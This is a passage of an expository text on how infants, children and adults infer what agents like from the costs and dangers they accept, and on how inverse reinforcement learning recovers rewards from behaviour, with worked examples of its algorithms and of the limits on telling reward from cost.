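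A more serious concern is that each experiment only narrowly cleared the threshold. If each had a 70% chance of detecting a real effect of this size, all three would succeed only about a third of the time. That is too likely to be suspicious, but other laboratories that use groups of 24 should expect some failures even if Liu and colleagues are right.

The design also allows a simpler interpretation. The circle jumped the medium barrier for the triangle but refused the same barrier for the square. An infant who noticed only these two events, and ignored the low and high barriers, could conclude without considering cost that the circle prefers the triangle. In *Dangerous Ground*, which uses the same design, Liu and colleagues report evidence against this interpretation from further analysis of the infants' looking.

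Finally, these families were not representative of people in general. Liu and colleagues recruited for *Dangerous Ground* from a database of Boston-area families. Of the families in the database who gave details, about 80% described their children as White, and 90% had a parent or guardian with a college degree.

### Danger as a cost

In all the 2017 experiments, the costlier action also looked different. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu and colleagues removed that difference by changing only the depth of a trench, as in Gjata and colleagues' experiment. The agent always made the same jump and landed safely. When Liu and colleagues asked 19 adults about such scenes, the width of a trench strongly affected how hard they thought a jump was and how likely they thought it was to succeed, far more than its depth did.

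The first experiment tested 32 thirteen-month-olds. The infants saw an agent jump a shallow trench for one character but refuse a medium one, then jump the medium trench for the other character but refuse a deep one. When the trenches were gone, infants looked for 24.6 seconds when the agent approached the character for which it had risked less and for 21.5 seconds when it approached the other (p = 0.039, two-tailed). They seem to have inferred the agent's preference from the danger it accepted, even though it was never harmed.

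Two further experiments tested whether infants expect an agent to avoid danger. In the first, 30 thirteen-month-olds looked longer when the agent jumped a deep trench although it could have reached an equally good goal across a shallow one. They didn't look longer at the deep trench when only a twinkling star appeared above it, so the trench itself didn't explain the difference. But before the jumps they had seen a ball shatter at the bottom of the deeper trenches, and they might have learned during the session to connect depth with breakage. Liu and colleagues therefore tested 42 infants aged 12 to 15 months over video calls, using a soft ball that squashed on landing and then sprang back into shape. These infants also looked longer when the agent jumped the deep trench, averaging 22.4 seconds compared with 17.6 for the shallow one.

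Ten-month-olds were less consistent. In the test of preference, 32 of them looked about equally long at the two choices (19.5 and 19.2 seconds). In the test of avoidance, one group of 30 looked longer at the deep jump, as the older infants had, but a group of 40 tested online did not. When Liu and colleagues pooled the avoidance experiments, they found a reliable difference between infants under and over one year. They found no reliable difference between the ages for the inference from danger to preference, so we can't conclude that this ability appears between 10 and 13 months. Liu and colleagues suggest that infants may learn about falls when they begin to stand and walk, but they didn't test this directly.

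Danger doesn't fit neatly into U = R − C if cost depends only on the action, because the jump is the same whatever lies below it. Liu and colleagues propose two ways to extend the formula. The simpler one subtracts a separate term for how dangerous the action is:

U = R − C − D

The other includes the possible results of the action, s, each weighted by its probability:

U = [the sum over s of P(s given the action) × R(s)] − C

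Suppose reaching the goal is worth 6, the jump takes an effort of 1, and the agent has a one in ten chance of falling. If a fall into a shallow trench is worth −5 and a fall into a deep one −20, the utilities are 5.4 − 0.5 − 1 = 3.9 and 5.4 − 2 − 1 = 2.4. The simpler formula can give the same numbers with suitable values of D. But if the edge becomes slippery and the chance of falling doubles, the second formula gives utilities of 2.8 and −0.2, so the agent should now refuse the deep jump. The simpler formula gives the same utilities as before unless the modeller also changes D.

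Only the second formula requires infants to consider something that might have happened but didn't. The experiments can't show whether they do, because the agent never fell and nothing suggested that some jumps were more likely to fail than others.

### What children infer about likes and abilities

Older children can simply say which treat a puppet prefers. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed five- and six-year-olds a puppet called Ernie and two boxes, one short and one tall. The experimenter explained that the tall box was hard for Ernie and made him tired. When a banana and a slice of watermelon were both on the short box, Ernie took the banana. When the banana was on the tall box and the watermelon on the short one, he took the watermelon. (The treats changed places for some of the children.)

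Ernie had taken each treat once, but only one of those choices was between equally costly options. Of the 16 children, 12 (75%) said he liked the banana more. In a control version, the treats lay on the table beside the boxes, so neither was harder to get, and 7 of 16 children (44%) picked the corresponding treat.

This result is weaker than it looks. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues report p < 0.05 for the 12 out of 16, but that holds only for a one-tailed test, and the two-tailed value is 0.077. Comparing the two groups directly with Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.15.

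Their second experiment is stronger and more interesting, because the children had to infer a cost. They heard that Cookie Monster liked cookies better than crackers, that Grover liked both equally, and that only one puppet could climb the tall box. Both puppets took the cookie when the cookie and the cracker were on the short box, but took the cracker when the cookie was on the tall box. The children then had to say which puppet couldn't climb.

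The puppets had acted identically, but their choices give different evidence about how well they climb. Suppose Grover values each treat at 3. He should take the cracker whenever the tall box is any harder to climb than the short one, so his choice is weak evidence about his ability. Suppose Cookie Monster values the cookie at 5 and the cracker at 2, and the short box costs him 1. He gets a utility of 1 from the cracker, so he would pass up the cookie only if the tall box cost him at least 4. His refusal is therefore stronger evidence that he can't climb, and 12 of 16 children named him as the puppet that couldn't. In a second version, with clovers and daisies, Grover had the strong preference, and 13 of 16 children named him. Across both versions, 25 of 32 children (78%) named the puppet with the strong preference, with a two-tailed p-value of about 0.002.

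In a third experiment, 16 children had to set up a test of whether the puppet could climb. Each got a treat that the puppet loved and one that it liked less, and had to put one on each box. Fourteen put the puppet's favourite treat on the tall box. Only this arrangement is useful, because a puppet whose favourite treat is on the short box will take it whether or not it can climb. Even then, a puppet that stays on the ground may be unable to climb or may not want the treat enough. The journal version, *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2015), reports four experiments with 96 children in all.

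Younger children can also compare people's abilities by how hard their tasks are. Chuey and colleagues showed four- and five-year-olds two people who each used ten blocks. One built a vertical tower and the other built a horizontal row, which is easier, and both finished at the same time. Asked who was better at building, 18 of 20 children tested in person (90%) and 17 of 20 tested online (85%) chose the person with the tower. The number of blocks and the time were equal, so the children must have considered the difficulty of the task. The 90% figure excludes seven children who failed a check question, and including them lowers it to 74%.

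Even two-year-olds seem to recognise that refusing to help reveals more about someone's values when helping would have been easy. In work by Jara-Ettinger, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz that Woo and colleagues cite, toddlers saw two agents refuse to help and judged the less competent one to be nicer.

Woo and colleagues studied how 16-month-olds respond to helpers. In their first experiment, two characters tried to push boulders up hills, one steep and one shallow. One helper gave a push to the character on the steep hill, and another to the character on the shallow hill. Of the 20 toddlers who then reached for a helper, 15 chose the one from the steep hill (p = 0.041). The toddlers might simply have admired that helper for taking on a harder job, so the second experiment, with 40 toddlers online, added a condition in which the same agents pushed only boulders and helped nobody. Toddlers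 looked longer at the agent from the steep hill when it had helped someone (13.8 vs. 10.7 seconds), but not when it had only pushed a boulder (11.7 vs. 12.6 seconds).

The third experiment gave both characters the same task and varied their strength instead. One had earlier pushed a large boulder up a shallow hill, and the other only a small one. Both now struggled with medium boulders on equally steep hills. The 32 toddlers looked longer at the helper that had aided the weaker character (14.2 seconds versus 10.5). This fits the assumption that cost depends on the agent as well as the situation.

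These experiments show less about the subtraction of cost from reward. A toddler could prefer the helper on the steep hill just by recognising that the climb is hard and liking those who make hard things easier. The toddlers also looked equally long at both kinds of helping, so they didn't seem to expect helpers to choose the needier character. By the age of three to five, according to research that Woo and colleagues cite, children think a person should help whoever has the harder task but should choose the easier task for herself when the rewards are equal.

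Other studies of how infants judge helpers have been hard to replicate. Woo and colleagues acknowledge some failures, but they point to a meta-analysis that found a preference for helpers over hinderers and to at least 13 supporting studies since. A meta-analysis can overstate an effect if laboratories don't publish their null results. When 37 laboratories in the ManyBabies project later ran the classic experiment with infants aged 5½ to 10½ months, 49% of the infants chose the helper, which is no better than chance. The toddlers in Woo and colleagues' study were older and had to choose between two helpers, so this result doesn't contradict theirs, but it is a reason to want samples larger than 20 or 40 toddlers.

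### Adults and finer judgments

Researchers can ask adults for numerical judgments and compare them with a model's predictions, as Jara-Ettinger and colleagues did in their conference paper on inferring costs and rewards together. Jara-Ettinger, Schulz and Tenenbaum extended this work in a 2020 article in *Cognitive Psychology*, testing the model on a wider range of tasks, such as predicting an agent's next choice and rating confidence that one object is worth more than another. They also compared the model with simpler versions of itself and with task-specific rules of thumb.

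The costs that agents accept can also reveal what they believe. In 2017, Chris Baker, Jara-Ettinger, Rebecca Saxe and Tenenbaum published an experiment about a hungry student on a campus with food trucks. He can see a Korean truck nearby, but a building hides the other parking space. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he was hoping for a Mexican truck, though none appears. He would have had no reason to look round the corner if he liked Korean food best or already knew what was there. Their model infers beliefs and desires together, and it matched people's ratings better than versions in which the student knew everything or walking cost nothing. It predicted judgments about desires somewhat more closely than judgments about beliefs.

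Gjata and colleagues' trench experiment is less encouraging, since adults' ratings of liking rose only slightly with depth and those of six- and seven-year-olds did not reliably rise. The tasks probably differ in difficulty, as it would be odd for children to lose by school age an inference they could make at one. The infants saw two goals in the same session and needed only to rank them, whereas the older children had to rate how much the agent liked each object. People may be much better at working out which of two things somebody prefers than at judging by how much.

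### Could simple cues explain the judgments?

An observer might do most of this with shortcuts, without considering utility. She could assume that agents prefer what they travel furthest for, or what they spend the most time on. Such rules usually give the right answer, because longer trips usually cost more. They can also be hard to distinguish from the full utility calculation, as the latest-move rule was in Baker and colleagues' mazes.

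Distance and duration can't fully explain these results. Infants inferred preferences from steeper ramps when the distance was the same, and from deeper trenches when the entire movement was the same. Four-year-olds judged the builders differently although both had taken equally long. The naive utility calculus needs only one assumption to explain all these experiments. Infants could instead be using several simple cues, such as height and distance, but that explanation needs a new rule for each new experiment.

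A broader rule, that agents prefer whatever lies behind the bigger obstacle, is harder to dismiss. Infants could follow it without any idea of effort or harm, and it would work in each of the infant experiments, because the agent always got past something larger to reach the preferred goal, whether a taller barrier, a steeper ramp, a wider gap or a deeper trench. Results from ten-month-olds count slightly against it. They responded to wider gaps in the 2017 study but not to deeper trenches in the same kind of test, although a deeper trench is bigger too. However, when Liu and colleagues compared the two results directly, the difference was not reliable (p = 0.15).

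Mixing the obstacles would best separate the two explanations. Each infant in the 2017 study saw only barriers, only ramps or only gaps, so none had to compare effort across types of obstacle. If infants put effort on a single scale, they should be able to compare a climb for one goal with a jump for another. They should also expect a strong agent and a weak one to respond differently to the same wall, which a rule about the size of obstacles can't predict.

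Liu and colleagues leave open what the scale would consist of. Infants might think of exertion as something an agent feels, apply an intuitive physics of force and work, or do both. The second possibility is closer to Gergely and Csibra's teleological stance, since an infant could measure work without attributing feelings to the agent.

Even if infants and children do combine reward with cost, the experiments don't show that they subtract. They might instead assume that agents go by the ratio of reward to cost. R is greater than C exactly when R/C is greater than 1, so both rules predict the same acceptances and refusals at every barrier, ramp and trench. When two goals cost the same to reach, both rules also favour the one with the greater reward. Their predictions can differ when an agent has to choose between a large reward at a high cost and a small reward at a low one. Suppose the first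 goal is worth 10 and costs 4, and the second is worth 4 and costs 1. The differences are 6 and 3, so an observer who assumes subtraction should expect the agent to take the first. The ratios are 2.5 and 4, so an observer who assumes division should expect it to take the second.

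## How does inverse reinforcement learning use the same assumption?

Engineers often have to give a machine a goal that they can't write down. To make a car drive well, they would have to list everything a good driver cares about, from pedestrians to stop signs, and say how much each matters. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to the field, uses this example to explain why researchers would rather infer the values from recordings of people driving. Methods that do this are called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). While reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that earns the most under a given reward function, IRL looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour.

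Inverse reinforcement learning is a form of inverse planning, but it works only if the people observed weigh reward against cost. If drivers choose their routes in some other way, the values an engineer infers from those routes may be wrong. The infant experiments didn't depend on the agent actually weighing reward against cost, since it was a cartoon circle with no values.

### A banana on a grid

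IRL usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. For example, a woman stands in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid of squares, and a banana lies in the top right. The states are the squares she can stand in, and the actions are steps up, down, left and right. The transition probabilities depend only on where she is and what she does, not on how she got there. As before, the banana is worth 6 to her and each step costs 0.5. The task ends when she reaches the banana. She is four steps away, so fetching it has a utility of 6 − 2 = 4.

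The value of a square, V(s), is the highest utility she can expect from there onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = the highest, over all actions a, of [r(s, a) + γ × the expected V of the next square]

Here r(s, a) is what she gains or loses at once by taking action a in square s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks whatever comes later. With γ = 1 and steps that always succeed, working backwards from the banana gives these values:

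| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 (banana) |
| **Middle** | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| **Bottom** | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The best move from any square is to a neighbouring square with a higher value. If one step in five failed and left her where she was, she would need 1.25 attempts per square on average, and the value of the starting corner would fall to 3.5.

Many IRL algorithms set γ below 1, which keeps the sums finite when a task has no end. But discounting also gives the woman a reason to hurry, even when steps have no cost. With γ = 0.9, a banana four steps away is worth about 3.9 to her now, before subtracting the cost of the walk. A direct route is therefore weak evidence that she minds walking, unless the observer knows how patient she is.

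### Reward and cost in one number

The Bellman equation needs only one number for each square and action, so a modeller can merge the two quantities:

r(s, a) = R(s) − C(a)

IRL usually recovers the net reward r without separating R from C. Suppose the woman always walks around the middle square. She may dislike standing there, which lowers R, or the floor may be sticky, which raises the cost of stepping off it (so C depends on the square as well as the action). The same net reward for the middle square could account for her behavior in either case.

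Engineers often don't distinguish reward from cost. A well-known practice grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook gives 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into lava and −0.04 for each step, so a step is a small negative reward. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) describes a search for other numbers that make the same actions best. One result was 0.61 for the goal, −1 for lava and −0.022 for a step. The goal is worth 25 steps under the first set and about 28 under the second. Lava is as bad as the goal is good under the first set, but 1.6 times as bad under the second. An observer couldn't tell from a perfect agent's choices on this grid which set it was using.

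Some algorithms restrict r further, to a function of the state alone. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) does this because observers typically have little information about the value of actions, and a model with too many free parameters would overfit. The cost of a step then has to be included in the rewards for squares, e.g. as −0.5 for every square without a banana. The woman incurs this cost when she stands still as well as when she walks, as in Baker and colleagues' maze model. If standing still actually has no cost, rewards on squares can't represent that.

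A method can keep cost separate if the researcher knows something more about the situation. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) describes a version of IRL in which the researcher already knows the reward and infers only the penalty for breaking a constraint. In another version, several experts have different aims but share a penalty:

rᵢ(s) = rᵢ⁺(s) + c(s)

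Here rᵢ⁺ is the reward specific to expert i, and c is the same for all experts. If couriers with different parcels all avoid one alley, they probably have a common reason to avoid it. However, c can also include anything else they have in common, such as a liking for shady streets.

### Making the observed actions win

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by asking which reward functions would make an agent's observed behaviour optimal. In the simplest case, the observer knows everything about the Markov decision process except the rewards, and knows what the agent does in every state. The algorithm then has four steps:

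1. Treat the reward of each state as an unknown number.
2. Write the value of each state, under the agent's actual policy, as a weighted sum of those unknowns.
3. For every state, require the observed action to lead to at least as much value, on average, as any other action.
4. Among the rewards that meet this requirement, pick the ones that maximise the total margin between the observed action and the next best, minus a penalty λ times the total size of the rewards. No reward may exceed a fixed bound.

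In matrix form, the third step is

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

where R lists the rewards, P* holds the transition probabilities under the observed actions and Pₐ those under action a. The product (I − γP*)⁻¹R is the list of values from the second step. All these conditions are linear in R, so a computer can find the best answer by linear programming, a standard and fast technique.

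The fourth step is necessary because too many reward functions pass the third. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, because it makes every action equally good.

A small example shows how much depends on the penalty. A cat lives on a row of three squares, and the right-hand one is in the sun. It always steps right, and once in the sun it stays there. Its only alternative is to step left, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. Let R₁, R₂ and R₃ be the rewards for each turn that it spends in the left, middle and right squares, and let γ = 0.9. The margins by which stepping right beats stepping left are then

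- in the left square, 0.9R₃ + 0.1R₂ − R₁
- in the middle square, 1.9R₃ − 0.9R₂ − R₁
- in the right square, R₃ − R₂

None of the margins may be negative, and together they come to 3.8R₃ − 1.8R₂ − 2R₁. If rewards have to lie between −6 and 6, the algorithm gives these answers:

| Penalty λ | Left | Middle | Right (sun) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | −6 | −6 | 6 |
| Between 1.8 and 2 | −6 | 0 | 6 |
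| Between 2 and 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a small penalty, the cat seems to hate the shade as much as it loves the sun. With a larger penalty, it seems only to love the sun, and with a very large one, it seems to have no preferences. The cat's behavior is the same in all three cases. Whether the inferred rewards include anything like a cost depends here on λ, which the researcher chooses, and the bound alone determines the size of the rewards.

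Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, suggest setting λ just below the value at which every reward becomes zero. For the cat, this puts a reward only on the sunny square. They tested the method on a 16 × 16 grid where the agent could move in four directions or stay, with a 10% chance of moving at random. In 1.65 seconds, the method recovered rewards with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true ones (1 means the same pattern, and a random guess would score about 0). The best action under the recovered rewards matched the agent's in 94% of the squares. Some of the mismatches may be ties, which the third step allows. The experiment tested only the algorithm, because the simulated agent did maximise the reward it was given.

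Zhu and colleagues want psychologists and neuroscientists to use the method to study the behaviour of people and animals. Most other IRL methods search for an answer step by step and can stop at one that is better than similar answers but not the best overall, which makes results hard to reproduce. The linear programme avoids this problem, but it can fail when an agent keeps switching goals. If an animal runs first to one end of a cage and then to the other, setting every reward to zero may be the only way to satisfy the inequalities. To fix this, Zhu and colleagues cut the record wherever the subgoal changes and estimate a separate reward for each stretch. When they tested this, they told the algorithm where to cut.

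*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a version that tolerates more error. Each observed action should beat every alternative by a margin of 1, but the method penalizes shortfalls instead of forbidding them, so a single mistake no longer rules out an otherwise good explanation.

### Giving every reward a probability

Ramachandran and Amir use Bayes' rule to assign probabilities to whole reward functions rather than picking one, much as the observer in the earlier banana example did for six possible rewards. They get the likelihood by applying the softmax rule at each action, as in Baker and colleagues' model. The probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the utility of taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards, and α corresponds to 1/κ.

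Suppose there are three equally likely candidates for the cat's reward: it gets 1 a turn in the sun, it gets 1 a turn in the left-hand square, or it gets 0 everywhere. An observer sees it step right twice and then stay in the sun for a turn. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the probabilities of this behaviour under the three candidates are 0.42, 0.01 and 0.125. The posterior is therefore 0.75 for liking the sun, 0.02 for liking the left-hand square and 0.23 for indifference. If the cat does the same thing on two more occasions, the probability that it likes the sun rises to 0.97. The behaviour is evidence against the all-zero reward, because an indifferent cat would wander, whereas the linear programme needed an extra rule to avoid that reward.

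On a grid with a thousand squares, each candidate is a list of a thousand numbers, and calculating Q* for one candidate means solving the full planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir therefore sample candidates with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It starts from a random list of rewards and finds the best policy for it. It then picks a neighbouring list and checks whether the policy is still the best. This check is quick, and if the policy is no longer the best, it usually needs only small changes. If the new list has a higher posterior, the algorithm moves there. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. Over time it visits plausible rewards more often than implausible ones, and the average of the lists it visits estimates the mean reward. An engineer who wants a machine to act on the agent's behalf can plan with this average, since Ramachandran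 and Amir prove that doing so minimises the expected loss.

The walk is still slow on large problems. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a successor that needs much less computation per step and also works with continuous states.

The prior lets a researcher add what she already knows, for example that most squares are worth very little and a few are worth a lot. It also explains the λ penalty as a belief that most states don't matter. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's algorithm, which uses this penalty, finds the most probable reward under a prior concentrated around zero, provided the agent is optimal and the observer knows its entire policy. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. The simulated agents were slightly imperfect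 because they either hadn't finished learning or planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

### Matching what drivers do

A city has too many roads to estimate a separate reward for each from a modest number of trips. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) instead describe each road by features, such as its type, its speed and the turns at its ends. The cost of a route is a weighted sum of its features, and the algorithm estimates the weights.

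It does so by matching feature counts. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A good model should produce the same totals, on average, for the same trips. If it does this for every feature that matters to the driver, its routes have the same average cost as hers under her own weights, even though those weights are unknown. But a model could also match the totals by avoiding interstates on every trip except one, on which it drove in circles for 136 miles. To exclude such solutions, Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over routes with the maximum entropy, which is the most even distribution that still matches the counts. This is softmax choice over whole routes with κ = 1, so the probability of a route is proportional to exp(−cost). Every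 route leads to the same destination, so the reward for arriving cancels out and only costs remain.

Suppose a driver can get to work by 6 miles of highway or 4 miles of local streets, and takes the highway on three days out of four. She averages 4.5 highway miles and 1 local mile a day. If the algorithm starts with a cost of 1 for every mile, it gives the highway a probability of 0.12 and predicts an average of 0.7 highway miles and 3.5 local miles. It then lowers the cost of highway miles, raises the cost of local miles and recalculates. The predicted averages match hers when a highway mile costs about 0.64 and a local mile about 1.24. Other pairs of costs would match too, as long as the local route costs 1.1 more in total than the highway route. Data from trips with other distances would narrow down the possible costs.

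Applying the softmax to whole routes gives different predictions from applying it at every junction. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. A driver who chooses at random between equally good roads at each junction takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The maximum-entropy rule applies the softmax to whole routes, so it gives each route a probability of one third. When the softmax is applied at every junction, the best route may not be the most probable one.

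### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. Over 12 weeks, GPS devices recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving. The researchers matched the recordings to a map with over 300,000 road segments, split them into about 13,000 trips, and dropped the roughly 30% that were too short, too noisy or too roundabout. They learned a single set of costs for 22 features from a fifth of the remaining trips. They then gave the model the start and end of each of the other 7,403 trips and compared its most probable route with the one the driver had taken:

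| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Routes at least 90% the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax at each junction, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning is a later method related to Ng and Russell's. The differences between the IRL methods are modest, and all did better than assuming that drivers take the fastest route. The drivers apparently cared about more than time, although the travel time estimates were also crude, since they used only each road's speed category.

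The raw costs have no natural unit, so Ziebart and colleagues converted them into seconds by assuming that interstate traffic moves at 65 miles an hour. A mile of interstate then has a cost of about 55 seconds, and the cost of any other road or turn measures how much interstate driving a driver would accept to avoid it. Each road segment also has a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds, which discourages routes made up of many short roads.

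*Navigate Like a Cabbie* used the same drivers but more features, including the time of day and traffic reports, and learned from 80% of the trips. Its predicted routes were at least 90% right for 61.0% of trips, compared with 44.0% when predicting the fastest route. Given the destination, the model predicted 93.2% of turns correctly, compared with 86.2% for the best method based on the roads just travelled. We can't tell from these results whether the method itself had improved, because both the features and the amount of training data had changed. The results are also from 2008, so they are weak evidence of how well current systems predict routes.

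Once the costs are known, we can also use Bayes' rule to infer where a driver is going, as Baker and colleagues did for goals in mazes. A taxi heading west is probably not going to the east side, because that route would be too costly. Ziebart and colleagues' best estimate of the destination was off by an average of 6.7 km after a tenth of the trip and 3.3 km after nine tenths.

The study gives some support to the claim that people's routes reflect costs, but it doesn't test whether they subtract cost from reward. The recordings contain only trips that drivers made, not trips they turned down because the fare wasn't worth the drive, so they can't put an upper limit on the reward of arriving. The learned costs are also an average over 25 people. When Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students about a familiar trip in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow, no route was the favourite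 of more than eight students in any of them.

### Is theory of mind inverse reinforcement learning?

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about other people's mental states. Jara-Ettinger argues in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (2019) that IRL can serve as a formal model of this ability. In reinforcement learning, a model of the world and a reward function together produce a policy, just as beliefs and desires produce intentions in theory of mind. An observer can then use inverse planning to infer a person's beliefs and desires from her actions.

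The success of IRL in engineering doesn't establish this second claim, about how people interpret others. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), a review for robot designers, makes a similar distinction. Its forward models describe how people decide, and its inverse models describe how people think about other people's decisions. A robot may need both. Jara-Ettinger describes robots that infer where pedestrians are heading so they can keep out of the way, which requires a good model of what pedestrians do. Other robots choose movements that make their goals obvious to people watching, which requires a good model of what those people will conclude.

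Jara-Ettinger acknowledges that researchers don't agree on which mental state a reward function stands for. They have treated it as a goal, a desire or an intention specific to one situation. The mapping also leaves open how to represent beliefs. IRL models often assign a probability to every possible state of the world, but people usually attribute only a few beliefs to others. If Sally sips from a coffee cup and spits out old wine, we conclude that she didn't know about the wine, without considering whether she knows the speed of sound. Jara-Ettinger suggests that an observer starts by assuming that Sally's beliefs are like the observer's own and tracks only the important differences.

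Inferring someone's desires takes more than assigning a reward to each state. Those rewards can predict where she will go next, but they don't explain why she values a state or what she would value somewhere new. Somebody who walks to a café may want the coffee, the company or both, and may have skipped a better café because of a meeting. An observer can't tell from her actions alone how many rewards and costs were involved, and so needs prior knowledge of what people tend to want in such situations. Jara-Ettinger adds that desires can also depend on one another in ways that a simple reward function doesn't capture.

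Inverting a planner also takes a lot of computation, which makes it slow in practice. A trained neural network can infer goals quickly, but the one that Jara-Ettinger discusses needed 32 million training examples to do so about as well as a six-month-old. A baby who learned that way would need almost 175,000 labelled examples a day. He proposes having a network make a fast first guess and a full planning model refine it.

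He also suggests that theory of mind, like other intuitive theories, may work well because it simplifies. Making a model of human choice more accurate could therefore make it worse at predicting how people interpret each other's choices. An engineer who wants to know what taxi drivers mind should include their habits and mistakes in the model, but a psychologist who wants to predict what a passenger will think of the driver should leave out whatever the passenger ignores.

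## When can reward and cost be told apart?

An observer could know exactly how a woman makes her choices, watch her fetch bananas for years, and still be unable to tell how much she likes them. Suppose, as before, that a banana is worth 6 to her and each step costs 0.5. Now suppose instead that a banana is worth 8 and getting out of her chair also costs 2. A banana n steps away has a utility of 6 − 0.5n in the first case and 8 − 2 − 0.5n in the second. These are equal at every distance, so she will fetch and refuse the same bananas in both cases.

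Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. A reward is identifiable if enough data could single it out from the other candidates. Here, no amount of data on bananas at other distances could do that. Three kinds of change to rewards and costs leave choices the same, and the woman's chair is an example of the third.

### Scale and zero

Multiplying U and κ by the same number leaves softmax choices unchanged. Suppose the woman fetches a banana from 8 steps away 88% of the time and from 16 steps away 12% of the time. The logarithm of her odds of going is (R − C)/κ, which is about 2 at 8 steps and −2 at 16. The eight extra steps lower it by 4, so each step costs 0.5κ and the banana is worth 6κ. Her choices therefore fit a reward of 6 and a step cost of 0.5 if κ is 1, or a reward of 12 and a step cost of 1 if κ is 2.

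Either way, a banana is worth 12 steps to her. The observer learns the exchange rate between bananas and steps, but not how strongly she feels about either. If another woman cared twice as much about both and chose twice as noisily, the two would behave identically, so the observer couldn't tell from their choices which of them would be more disappointed to miss out on a banana.

The second change adds the same constant to every goal's reward. In the opening example, the apple and the banana had utilities of 4 and 3, so with κ = 1 the woman takes the apple 73% of the time if she has to take one of them. Subtracting 10 from both rewards gives utilities of −6 and −7, and she still takes the apple 73% of the time. But if she can also take neither, for a utility of 0, she does so about 1% of the time in the first case and 99.7% in the second. An observer who sees how often she takes neither can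 tell the two cases apart. This assumes that doing nothing has a utility of 0. If doing nothing bores her, every reward the observer infers is relative to the utility of being bored.

Adding a constant to every step, however, can change which route is best in a task that ends, because the constant is added more times on a longer route. Adding 1 to every step of the banana walk would turn each step's cost of 0.5 into a gain of 0.5, so the woman would do better to take a detour.

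### Moving value from one step to another

The third change is harder to notice. An agent can walk from A to B and then from B to its goal, G. Each step costs 1 and reaching G is worth 5, so the first step pays −1 and the second pays 4. The agent can also stop at A or B, which pays 0. Now choose a number for each place, called its potential and written Φ. Whenever the agent moves, add the potential of the place it enters and subtract the potential of the place it leaves. With a potential of 1 at B and 0 elsewhere, the payments become:

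| Move or path | Original payment | Payment after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 0 |
| B to G | 4 | 3 |
| Stop at B | 0 | −1 |
| **Whole path A, B, G** | **3** | **3** |
| **Whole path A, B, stop** | **−1** | **−1** |
| **Stop at A** | **0** | **0** |

The first step now seems to have no cost, although every complete path has the same total as before. The original costs could describe someone who minds both steps equally, and the new costs could describe someone who doesn't mind the first step but hates to give up halfway, yet both people would behave the same.

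A larger potential has a stranger effect. With a potential of 4 at B, the first step pays 3 and the second pays nothing, so B looks like the goal. The woman's chair works the same way with a negative potential. Giving every place where she is on her feet a potential of −2 makes getting up cost 2 more and makes the banana worth 2 more. (It also makes sitting down again without a banana worth 2.)

This is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, developed as a way to give a learning machine extra rewards without changing what it ought to do. In general, the payment for moving from state s to state s′ becomes

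r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor and Φ is zero wherever the task ends. Along any path, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except the one at the start, which is the same for every plan. If an engineer instead paid a bonus of 3 for each arrival at B and took nothing back on leaving, an agent that could walk back to A would shuttle between the two forever, making a profit of 1 per round trip. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in shaping to rewards that don't come from a potential.

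*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, apart from multiplying rewards by a positive number, shaping is the only change that keeps the same plans best in every environment. But an observer who watches an agent in just one environment can't rule out changes that would alter the best plan only in others.

### What unlimited data could reveal

How much an observer can learn in one environment depends on how the agent chooses. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which rewards fit each kind of data. They assume unlimited data, an agent that follows the assumed choice rule exactly, and a Markov decision process with finitely many states, whose transition probabilities and discount factor the observer knows.

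A perfect maximiser's behaviour shows only which actions are best in each state. On the path from A to G, it always goes to G. If each step costs 1, it would do this for any reward above 2, so a reward of 2.1 fits its behaviour as well as 5 or 500.

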